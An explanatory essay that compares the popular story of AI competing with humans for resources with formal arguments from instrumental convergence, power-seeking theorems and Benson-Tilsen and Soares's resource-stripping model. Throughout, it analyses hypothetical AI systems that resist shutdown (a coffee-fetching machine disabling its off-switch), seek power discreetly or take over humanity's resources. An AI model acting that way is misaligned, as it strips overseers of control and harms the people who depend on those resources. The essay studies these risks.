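# Would AI Compete with Humans for Resources? The Popular Story and the Formal Arguments Compared

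## Two ways of arguing that AI would be dangerous

One of the most drastic worries about artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI systems will become more capable than people and then take over the land, energy and materials people depend on. Humanity might die out as a result, or survive with no say in its own future. Researchers call dangers on this scale existential risks. People argue for this danger in two ways, which have less in common than their shared conclusion suggests.

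The popular argument is that AI would compete with humans for resources. AI systems need electricity, metals, water and land, and people need much the same things. Since supplies are limited, the argument goes, AI systems will eventually fight people for them and win because they are smarter. This argument treats AI as a rival species or nation, and it persuades people because it resembles familiar history, such as wars over oil.

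Many researchers rely instead on the argument from instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, such as more money, more computers, or a lower risk of being shut down. So a capable AI system will tend to seek power whatever its goal, even a harmless one. The argument doesn't assume that the AI is hostile or has bodily needs. Harm to people is a by-product, and the argument needs several further steps to reach it.

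The resource-competition story and the argument from instrumental convergence are different arguments, since either can fail while the other holds. If AI systems came to need very little, or energy became too cheap to fight over, the resource-competition story would lose its main premise, but a capable system might still have reason to stop people from switching it off. The convergence argument would not apply to AI systems that never had goals of their own, though their data centres could still compete with towns for water.

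### Agents, goals and power

An agent is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to bring about certain outcomes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the clear example of a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then makes it. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is more like a reflex. The Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as an agent under Carlsmith's test because it chooses moves by looking ahead in a model of the game, but a thermostat does not. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) adds the more current example of a language model that is given a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan, and carries it out using feedback from its surroundings.

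A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If one person flies to San Francisco to see a sister and another flies there to close a business deal, their final goals differ, but they share the instrumental goal of getting a ticket. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Survival is the standard example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

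Much of the formal work describes goals with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to show how much an agent values it, and an expected-utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose Ana rates dinner at her favourite restaurant 10, dinner at the dull place next door 6, and going hungry 0. The favourite has a free table half the time, but if she goes there first and finds it full, the dull place will have closed. Trying the favourite has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while the dull place gives her a certain 6, so a maximiser eats at the dull place. If Ana can phone ahead to ask about the table, she gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. The phone is a small example of a convergent good, because a free call can raise her expected utility and cannot lower it, whatever ratings she gives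 the three outcomes.

"Power" has two senses here. In the formal sense, it is the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, whether or not anyone else loses power as a result. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a definition of this kind. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that whoever names a topping gets it. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power.

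In everyday use, "power" means power over others, such as a landlord's power to evict a tenant at will. This kind of power is rivalrous, meaning that when one party has more of it, others have less. Carlsmith remarks that "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking", and the pizza example shows why. A reader who hears that AI systems will seek power thinks of the kind the landlord has over the tenant.

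### From Minsky's machine to Bostrom's two theses

The best-known early example comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. Minsky imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He speculated that it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs faster. The machine's goal doesn't mention the Earth or people, and it would use matter only because computers are made of it.

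The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned the example into a general thesis. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". They would try to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from tampering, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a condition that is easy to leave out when retelling the argument.

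*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, uses the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so being unplugged is a very bad outcome by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. More space, time, matter and free energy would help with almost any goal, including chess, so the robot will also try to get them, with no built-in concern for who suffers in the process. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is vivid, but it brings a human character into an argument that was supposed to do without one.

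Omohundro argued that such a robot would behave like an expected-utility maximiser because any other behaviour wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel from New York to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such circular preferences. Tarsney adopts expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption but doubts the arguments that all highly optimised systems must become expected-utility maximisers, and Carlsmith tries to do without the assumption.

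Omohundro's later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reduced each drive to a conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help, then try to get more resources. He granted that some goals are exceptions, since a system whose goal is to turn itself off has no use for self-protection, but he thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems. He also wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines human-compatible goals was extremely hard, so one can accept the drives without expecting disaster.

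The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like thirst. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, yet people with all sorts of final goals file one, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else. Bostrom put forward two theses:

- The orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
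- The instrumental convergence thesis: there are some things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that a machine would be wise or kind just because it was very intelligent. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom draws no conclusion from it about which goals engineers will find easy to build in. The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to doubt that a machine with a dull goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would not interfere with people.

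Bostrom begins his paper by warning against picturing machines as people, or even as animals. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would be unsurprising if it cared about food, injury or predators. An artificial mind need not care about any of these as ends in themselves. This weakens the resource-competition story wherever it relies on the image of a rival species. Yet by the end of the paper, Bostrom's argument comes close to that story. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself, and Bostrom notes in a footnote that human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". However, an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it can't gather resources easily or if it faces competitors of similar strength.

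### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report adds the steps needed to get from Bostrom's two theses to a prediction of catastrophe. It makes six claims about the world by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. The short labels for these claims come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument.

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power (research, strategy, persuasion and the like), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
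2. Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
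5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

A system is misaligned when it has goals that the people who built or use it would not want it to have. Carlsmith worries most about misaligned systems that also seek power. A misaligned system running an electricity grid might, in certain storms, supply town A and leave town B dark. People may suffer badly, but they can notice the fault and correct it. The danger is of a different kind if the system also hacks into extra computers or resists its operators when they try to take back control of the grid.

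The argument uses instrumental convergence to support two premises. On Thorstad's reading, people defend Power-Seeking by saying that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and Alignment Difficulty by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would have no value. Theorems about power-seeking could therefore support both premises, though they would support Power-Seeking more directly. Alignment Difficulty also depends on facts about training. Developers might penalise any power-seeking they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* raises the possibility that this would teach a system to seek power discreetly. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that ordinary training might produce systems that never consider plans to seek power, and for that reason calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim.

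Theorems of this sort don't show whether anyone can build the systems or whether people could stop them in time. Carlsmith's estimates indicate how much that leaves open. In April 2021 he put the probability that all six premises hold at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. His 2021 estimate for Possibility alone was around 65 per cent, which implies a probability of roughly 8 per cent that the other five premises all hold if the systems can be built. None of the six premises requires AI systems to need what people need. Resources appear under Power-Seeking, as one of several kinds of useful thing.

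### What a theorem can and cannot do

Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the earlier case for convergence as "purely philosophical" and set out to support it with a mathematical model of an agent that gathers resources. Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about agents that keep their options open. Many people already found the argument obvious and others found it absurd, which raises the question of what a proof adds.

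A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, so anyone who gives those assumptions together a probability of at least 70 per cent must give the conclusion at least 70 per cent too. Someone who thinks the assumptions are false gets no reason from the proof to accept the conclusion, though it might still be true for some other reason. For example, the proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees assumes a flat surface, so a surveyor laying out a garden can rely on it, but a navigator plotting a triangle across the Pacific can't, because the Earth is curved. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limit, claiming to have vindicated Omohundro and Bostrom only "insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

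A proof also applies only to terms as it defines them. Turner and colleagues prove results about power in a formal sense, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek that kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales. To show that an agent would seek power over others, one needs a separate argument about when one agent's gain is another's loss.

The mathematics is still useful because building a model requires people to write down their assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted a model partly to find out under which assumptions an intelligent agent would trade with others, leave part of the world alone, or strip it of resources. People who tell the resource-competition story usually don't list their assumptions, so a skeptic has to guess what would count as evidence against it.

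### Five points of comparison

Five questions bring out where the two arguments differ.

*What motive does the argument assume?* The resource-competition story assumes need and rivalry, and often ill will. The instrumental convergence argument assumes only that the agent has a final goal and some skill at finding means to achieve it. The agent may be indifferent to people, which means it places no value, positive or negative, on what happens to them or to the place where they live.

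In the popular story, the AI seeks land, energy and materials. Omohundro and Bostrom list these among the things an AI would seek, along with survival, better technology and unchanged goals. The later theorems concern power in general, formally defined.

The resource-competition story assumes that humans lose, since the AI competes for their supplies. Under the formal definition, one agent can gain power without another losing any, as the pizza example shows. Anyone who argues from convergence to human loss therefore has to show that the power in question is rivalrous, meaning that an AI's gain would leave humans with less.

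Thorstad and Bostrom give contrasting examples of how much an agent would take to serve its goals. Money serves many of Thorstad's goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as doing so had no drawback for it and it had no better use for its time.

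*How likely is it?* "Possible", "more likely than not for a goal picked at random" and "likely for the systems that companies will build" are different claims, and readers can mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. How high the probability must be before a person worries is a separate question. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, but writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

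## The popular case: machines that want what people need

The resource-competition story comes in three versions. In one, AI is a hostile rival. In another, it has nothing against people but uses their land and matter for something else. In the third, AI systems that gather resources outlast those that don't, as weeds take over a garden without any plan to. An objection that defeats one version may not affect the others, so it matters which one a person means.

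### A rival species

The rivalry version is as old as the word "robot", whose first recorded use was in a play about robots rebelling against humanity, according to Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. The argument doesn't require a rebellion. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that an advanced AI might redesign itself faster and faster, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compares humans with other animals. Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are cleverer.

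Written out as premises, the rivalry version looks like this:

1. AI systems will need electricity, land, water and materials that people also need.
2. There will not be enough for both.
3. AI systems will come to treat people as an opposing side and will be willing to fight them.
4. AI systems will be more capable than people, so they will win.

The third premise is the weakest. Human tribes and nations do see outsiders as opponents, but it is unclear why AI systems would form a group of their own. They have competing owners, and a trading program in London shares no obvious goal with a warehouse robot in Ohio.

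The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked this premise in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. Humans also want to dominate rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. An engineer needn't build those desires into an intelligent machine. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made much the same case in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article for *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with social dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain it, but that intelligence by itself no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

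This seems right as an objection to the rivalry version. It is also very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a reason to worry, since intelligence doesn't bring kindness either. *A Primer On Risks From AI*, a forum post, applies this point to evolution, arguing that millions of years of competition also gave humans altruism and compassion, which a designed agent would not have acquired either.

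### Ants in the way of a dam

Ten months after the BBC interview, Hawking gave a different argument in a question session on Reddit. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) summarised the session, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reproduces his exchange with a teacher who asked what to tell students interested in AI. Hawking answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

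The ants in this example need a dry nest, and the engineers want a reservoir. These different goals conflict only because both require the same valley, and using the land for one prevents using it for the other. So the indifference version doesn't have to assume that machines need what people need, only that they have a use for it.

The best-known line of the argument comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s. He wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The line ends a passage about an AI that can rearrange matter at the molecular scale. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail because it could remake the solar system to suit its goal. Doing so would kill everyone unless the AI considered the effect on living things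 when choosing what to change.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) printed a later version during a debate with Yudkowsky. In this version, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, and "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". An opportunity cost is what someone gives up by not putting a thing to its next best use. For example, a farmer who keeps a meadow for wildflowers gives up the wheat that could grow there. Caplan, who argued the skeptical side, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

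The indifference version has these premises:

1. Someone builds a very capable AI system whose final goals give no weight to people.
2. More matter, energy and space would help the system achieve those goals.
3. The matter, energy and space that people depend on are within its reach and worth its while to take.
4. People cannot stop it.

Premise 2 is instrumental convergence applied to physical resources, which makes this version a popular retelling of the researchers' argument. To support premise 4, defenders of this version often appeal to machines that improve themselves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues take this idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would far surpass human intelligence. Premise 3 is also open to challenge, since taking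 things from people might use up more resources than trading with them.

The first premise is probably the weakest. The orthogonality thesis is that such a system is possible, but the argument also requires that someone build one. "Not automatically nice" is also a much weaker claim than "gives no weight to people". A system that gave people only a little weight might still leave them the Earth if it could achieve its goals elsewhere.

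Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to fill this gap in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until it behaves well on the examples they have, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives engineers little control over what the system ends up wanting. They compare training to human evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, a system trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that only resembled helpfulness in training. If such a system became powerful enough, its power plants and computers could make the planet too hot for people to survive. It might also kill people deliberately, to stop them from building another superintelligence that would compete with it.

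The analogy with sweeteners shows how training can miss its target, but not by how much. Evolution also left most people caring about their children, which is fairly close to what it selected for. The analogy can't settle whether training would leave an AI system with a trace of concern for people or none, because that depends on the particular training method.

The indifference version does answer Pinker, Zador and LeCun, because none of its premises involves a drive to dominate. In an online debate that followed the 2019 article, Stuart Russell described a toy problem in which a machine scores points only for fetching coffee. A person has some small chance of switching the machine off, and the machine can press a button that disables the person. The highest-scoring plan includes pressing the button, although the machine has no hatred, love of power or survival instinct. LeCun replied that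 this could matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them such goals without safeguards. That may be true, but it is an objection about what engineers would allow, which is the subject of premise 1, rather than about what machines would want by nature.

### Survival of the greediest

Pinker's objection also assumes that machines won't go through anything like the process that made people competitive. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, thinks they might. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and web browsers went through something similar when Chrome displaced Internet Explorer and Microsoft then built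 its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers make new systems by modifying old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks worries about which ones will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will usually earn more, and competitors will copy them. Systems that are harder to switch off will stay in use longer. A system with more influence and resources will also do its owner's work better, which gives the owner a reason to keep it and other people a reason to buy it.

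Hendrycks calls these traits "selfish", meaning that they help a system spread, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. One of the paper's examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite with no malice or plan. It makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

The premises of the evolutionary version are:

1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.
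2. Systems that gather resources and influence, and that are hard to switch off, spread faster than systems that don't.
3. Competition between companies and between countries prevents people from weeding such systems out.
4. After many generations, such systems control most of what people depend on, and people can't take it back.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the weakest. People have controlled selection before, and when they bred wolves into dogs, the dogs were friendlier than the wolves. Customers and developers now do most of the selecting among AI systems, and Hendrycks's list of traits that help a system spread begins with being useful to its user. Hendrycks answers that a company can't be choosy when its rivals aren't, and that people will leave more of the choosing to AI systems as those systems start to design their successors. But he also grants that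 unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which natural selection depends. How much coordination it would take is unclear. Ordinary product regulation already stops some dangerous goods from spreading, even when they are cheaper.

The word "selfish" also has a broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret, because humans then have less control. By that standard, an AI research assistant that did exactly what its employer asked could count as selfish. Much selfishness of this kind might occur without any AI taking resources for itself.

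Unlike the convergence argument, the evolutionary version doesn't require AI systems to have final goals or make plans. A program that happened to be hard to uninstall could spread in the way Hendrycks describes. Evidence that AI systems are poor planners would therefore weaken the convergence argument much more than the evolutionary one.

### Why rivalry comes readily to mind

The popular version has the worst premise of the three, but it may be the easiest to imagine. Psychologists who study prejudice between human groups distinguish realistic threats, which are to a group's jobs, safety or material resources, from identity threats, which are to what makes the group distinctive. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested whether robots provoke both. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. One version presented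 the robots as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and the other presented them as able only to follow commands. Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds, had more negative attitudes to robots, and opposed robotics research more strongly. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the opposition, and realistic threat was often the more important.

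An earlier experiment from the same research group suggests that ability alone doesn't produce the effect. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 American adults a four-minute mock documentary with an interview of either an android that closely resembled its human engineer or NAO, a small robot that is clearly a machine. Half the videos also claimed that such robots could outperform humans at activities such as tennis and chess. Among viewers who heard that claim, those who saw the android rated the realistic threat from robots at 4.88 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 for those who saw NAO. Among viewers who didn't hear it, the ratings were 4.33 and 4.49, too close to count as a difference. Identity threat followed the same pattern. People seem to have felt most threatened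 by a machine that looked human and was said to outperform humans, which fits the idea of a rival better than the idea of a powerful tool.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. Pauketat and colleagues had 254 American adults read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In one description, Corion could never turn itself on. In the other, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Participants who read the second description rated Corion's autonomy at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 12 for the first, but their ratings of perceived harm from AI in general were only about half a point higher out of seven. Two further experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, found the effect again, though it was tiny in the larger one. Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments,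 but it made people somewhat more inclined to say that AIs deserve fair treatment.

These studies measure a general sense of threat, so they can't show that people expect a fight over electricity or land. Two items on the 2016 scale for realistic threat concerned job losses and human safety, and a person worried about either could score high without thinking about resources such as electricity or land.

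Research on zero-sum thinking comes closer to the idea of competition. In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) define these beliefs as the conviction that one party's gains inevitably come at others' expense, regardless of how resources are actually distributed. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis tested for this belief in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, using two surveys with representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media, with 39,004 people in all. Most respondents thought that people lose autonomy when technology gains it. This belief made them less willing to adopt new technology, but the aversion shrank when the technology's goals matched their own. In an earlier report, *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products*, the same team (Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis, 2023)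 pointed out that the belief is often mistaken, because a product that does the chores by itself leaves its owner freer.

The loss in those studies was of autonomy. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which the loss was of identity. Zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI made people averse to AI because they felt it threatened what makes humans special. The aversion was stronger when AI was superior and weaker when the task was dangerous, perhaps because people mind less being outdone at work they would rather not do. Neither line of research covered energy, water or land, but both suggest that many people already assume a gain for machines is a loss for humans. Someone who assumes that will find premise 2 of the rivalry version easy to accept.

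Other findings suggest that people don't simply side with humans against machines. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) asked 500 people to divide resources between themselves and another agent, human or AI, after both had estimated the number of dots in an image. People discriminated against AI and human partners to a similar degree, and whether the partner's answer agreed with theirs mattered more than whether the partner was human. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* describes games in which players generally trusted robots that disobeyed an instruction in order to get them a better result more than robots whose disobedience made no difference to the result. So a machine's independence doesn't always alarm people, and their reaction may depend on whether they think the machine is acting in their interest.

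### Data centres and who is competing with whom

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggested that people might react worse to robots if they expected fiercer competition for scarce resources. They didn't test the idea, but disputes over data centres now give people a reason to expect such competition. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world total. The share can be far higher locally. Ireland's statistics office found that data centres used 21 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban homes did. In the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned the figure only after the city went to court to keep it from a newspaper.

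These cases support premise 1 of the rivalry version, since AI systems run on electricity and many data centres use water for cooling. But not all of this consumption is due to AI, because data centres also store photographs and process payments. More importantly, the disputes are among people and organisations, not between people and machines. In The Dalles, the parties were a company that wanted cheap cooling, a city government that wanted the company's investment, and residents and journalists who wanted to know how much water was going where. The data centre would have used less water if Google had built it differently.

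A town that objects to a data centre can use planning law, water permits and electricity prices, which work because the people who run the data centre answer to courts and customers. The rivalry and indifference versions concern an AI that takes resources against its owners' wishes, whereas Google's data centres used the water because Google wanted them to. The disputes are more relevant to the evolutionary version, in which people hand resources to AI systems one decision at a time because they fear losing to a competitor. A city that approves a data centre because another city would otherwise get it is under the kind of pressure Hendrycks describes, although it can still refuse.

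## A formal model of an agent that strips resources

The indifference version of the popular story depends on the claim that an AI system with a use for the valley will flood it if the system doesn't care about the ants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to work out when such claims are true. Theirs is the closest of the formal arguments to the popular story, because it concerns the resources in a particular place rather than power in general. The mathematics is easy, and they warn that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are still useful because they show how much an agent would have to care about a place to leave it alone.

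### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. Each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, such as "forest" or "covered in solar panels". At each time step, the agent chooses an action for every region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action there, so clearing a forest in one region never changes the weather in another.

The agent also has a stock of resources. At each step it can send some of them to the regions, and what it sends to a region determines which actions it can take there. If it sends a bulldozer, for example, it can clear the forest. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and anything the agent doesn't send out stays in the stock. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also count a technology as a resource if it lets the agent turn some resources into others.

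The agent's utility function scores only the final state of the universe, after the agent has stopped acting. The total is a sum over regions:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here Uᵢ(*s*ᵢ) is the value the agent places on the final state of region *i*. Some ordinary preferences can't be written as a sum of such values over separate regions. Suppose someone wants at least one rainforest to survive and doesn't mind which. The value of saving the Congo's forest then depends on whether the Amazon's survives.

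A strategy is a list of what the agent does and where it sends its resources at every step. The agent picks a strategy with the highest total utility among those the rules allow. If several strategies tie, the agent may pick any of them.

The theorems use four more terms:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of the region. It places the same value on a city there as on a crater.
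- A *null action* produces no new resources.
- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns, at every step, whatever resources it used, and that produces new resources at some step.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

A null action can still do harm, as when an agent burns down a city for no gain, and a non-null action can be harmless, as when it collects driftwood from a beach. So a theorem that the agent will take a non-null action where people live shows only that the agent will get something from that place. Whether the people suffer depends on what the agent has to do to get it.

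Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later generate at least that much. Their definition is stricter, since it requires a plan to return within each time step what it used in that step. The panels qualify only if one time step is long enough for them to generate the energy used to make them.

### Three theorems about taking the lunch

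A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it needs only resources that the strategy isn't using in other regions. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose *b* is an optimal strategy and *c* is a cheap lunch in region *i* that is compatible with *b*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, some optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

If *b* already includes such an action, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, let the agent follow *c* in region *i* and *b* everywhere else. The other regions end up as before, and the agent doesn't care how region *i* ends up, so the total utility is the same. Theorem 1 therefore shows that taking the lunch is no worse than leaving it, so an agent that already had everything it wanted might do either.

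The next theorem shows why the agent would take it. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without new resources from region *i*. Let *v* be the utility it gets from those regions under a plan that uses resources from a compatible cheap lunch in region *i*.

**Theorem 2.** If the agent is indifferent to region *i* and *v* > *u*, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

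The agent is indifferent to region *i*, so the region adds the same constant, *k*, to the agent's total utility whatever happens there. Taking the lunch gives a total of *v* + *k*. A strategy with only null actions in region *i* gets no new resources from it, so its total is at most *u* + *k*. Because *u* is less than *v*, no such strategy is optimal. The proof holds whether the agent wants paperclips or rainforests in the other regions, as long as extra resources would help it get more of them.

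Theorem 3 covers agents that do care about region *i*. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the values the agent places on the region's best and worst states.

**Theorem 3.** If *v* > *u* + Δᵢ, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

At worst, taking the lunch turns the region from its best state into its worst, which lowers the agent's utility by Δᵢ. The gain elsewhere is *v* − *u*. If *v* − *u* is larger than Δᵢ, the agent takes the lunch even though it cares about the region. In the same way, an engineer who would pay £50 to save an anthill will still flood it if moving the dam costs £1 million.

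This theorem is the most important of the three for comparing the formal argument with the popular story. In this model, a little concern for humans makes no difference when the gain is large, whereas people who tell the popular story tend to ask whether an AI would care about humans at all, as if any concern would be enough. The theorem concludes only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in the region, not that it would strip the region bare. It also doesn't show that concern greater than the gain would keep the region safe.

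### A universe of six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region holds the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered matter). At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible at the end, but it may value a 1 more in some regions than in others.

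Suppose there are two regions, *h* and *a*. People live in region *h*, which holds 1, 1, 1, while region *a* holds 0, 0, 0. Each 1 in region *a* is worth one point, and each 1 in region *h* is worth *w* points. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to burn one of *a*'s bits to get the energy to change another. Region *a* ends as X, 1, 0 and scores 1. Burning the last 0 would yield a unit of energy but leave nothing to spend it on. If the agent burns one bit of *h*, it can change one 0 in *a* and then burn the second to change the third, which scores 2. Burning a second bit of *h* doesn't raise *a*'s score, because the agent changes two 0s and still lacks the energy for the third. With all three bits of *h*, it can turn the whole of *a* into 1s. Adding *w* points for each 1 left in *h* gives these totals:

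| Bits of *h* burned | Points from *a* | Total, *w* = 0 | Total, *w* = 0.25 | Total, *w* = 0.75 | Total, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.25 | **7** |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | **3.5** | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | **3** | **3** | 3 | 3 |

With a weight of 0 on *h*, the agent burns all of *h* and scores 3, compared with 1 for leaving it alone. This is Theorem 2 with *u* = 1 and *v* = 3. With a weight of 0.25, the agent cares about *h* but still burns all of it, because doing so scores 3 and leaving it alone scores 1.75. The most it can lose in *h* is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is less than the 2 it gains in region *a*, so Theorem 3 applies.

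With a weight of 0.75, the most the agent can lose in *h* is 2.25, which is more than the gain of 2. Theorem 3 no longer applies, but the agent still burns one bit, because it loses 0.75 by doing so and gains 1. An agent may care enough about a place not to destroy it and still take the parts that are worth more to it elsewhere. In this small universe, the agent burns everything if the weight is below 0.5, one bit if it is between 0.5 and 1, and nothing if it is above 1.

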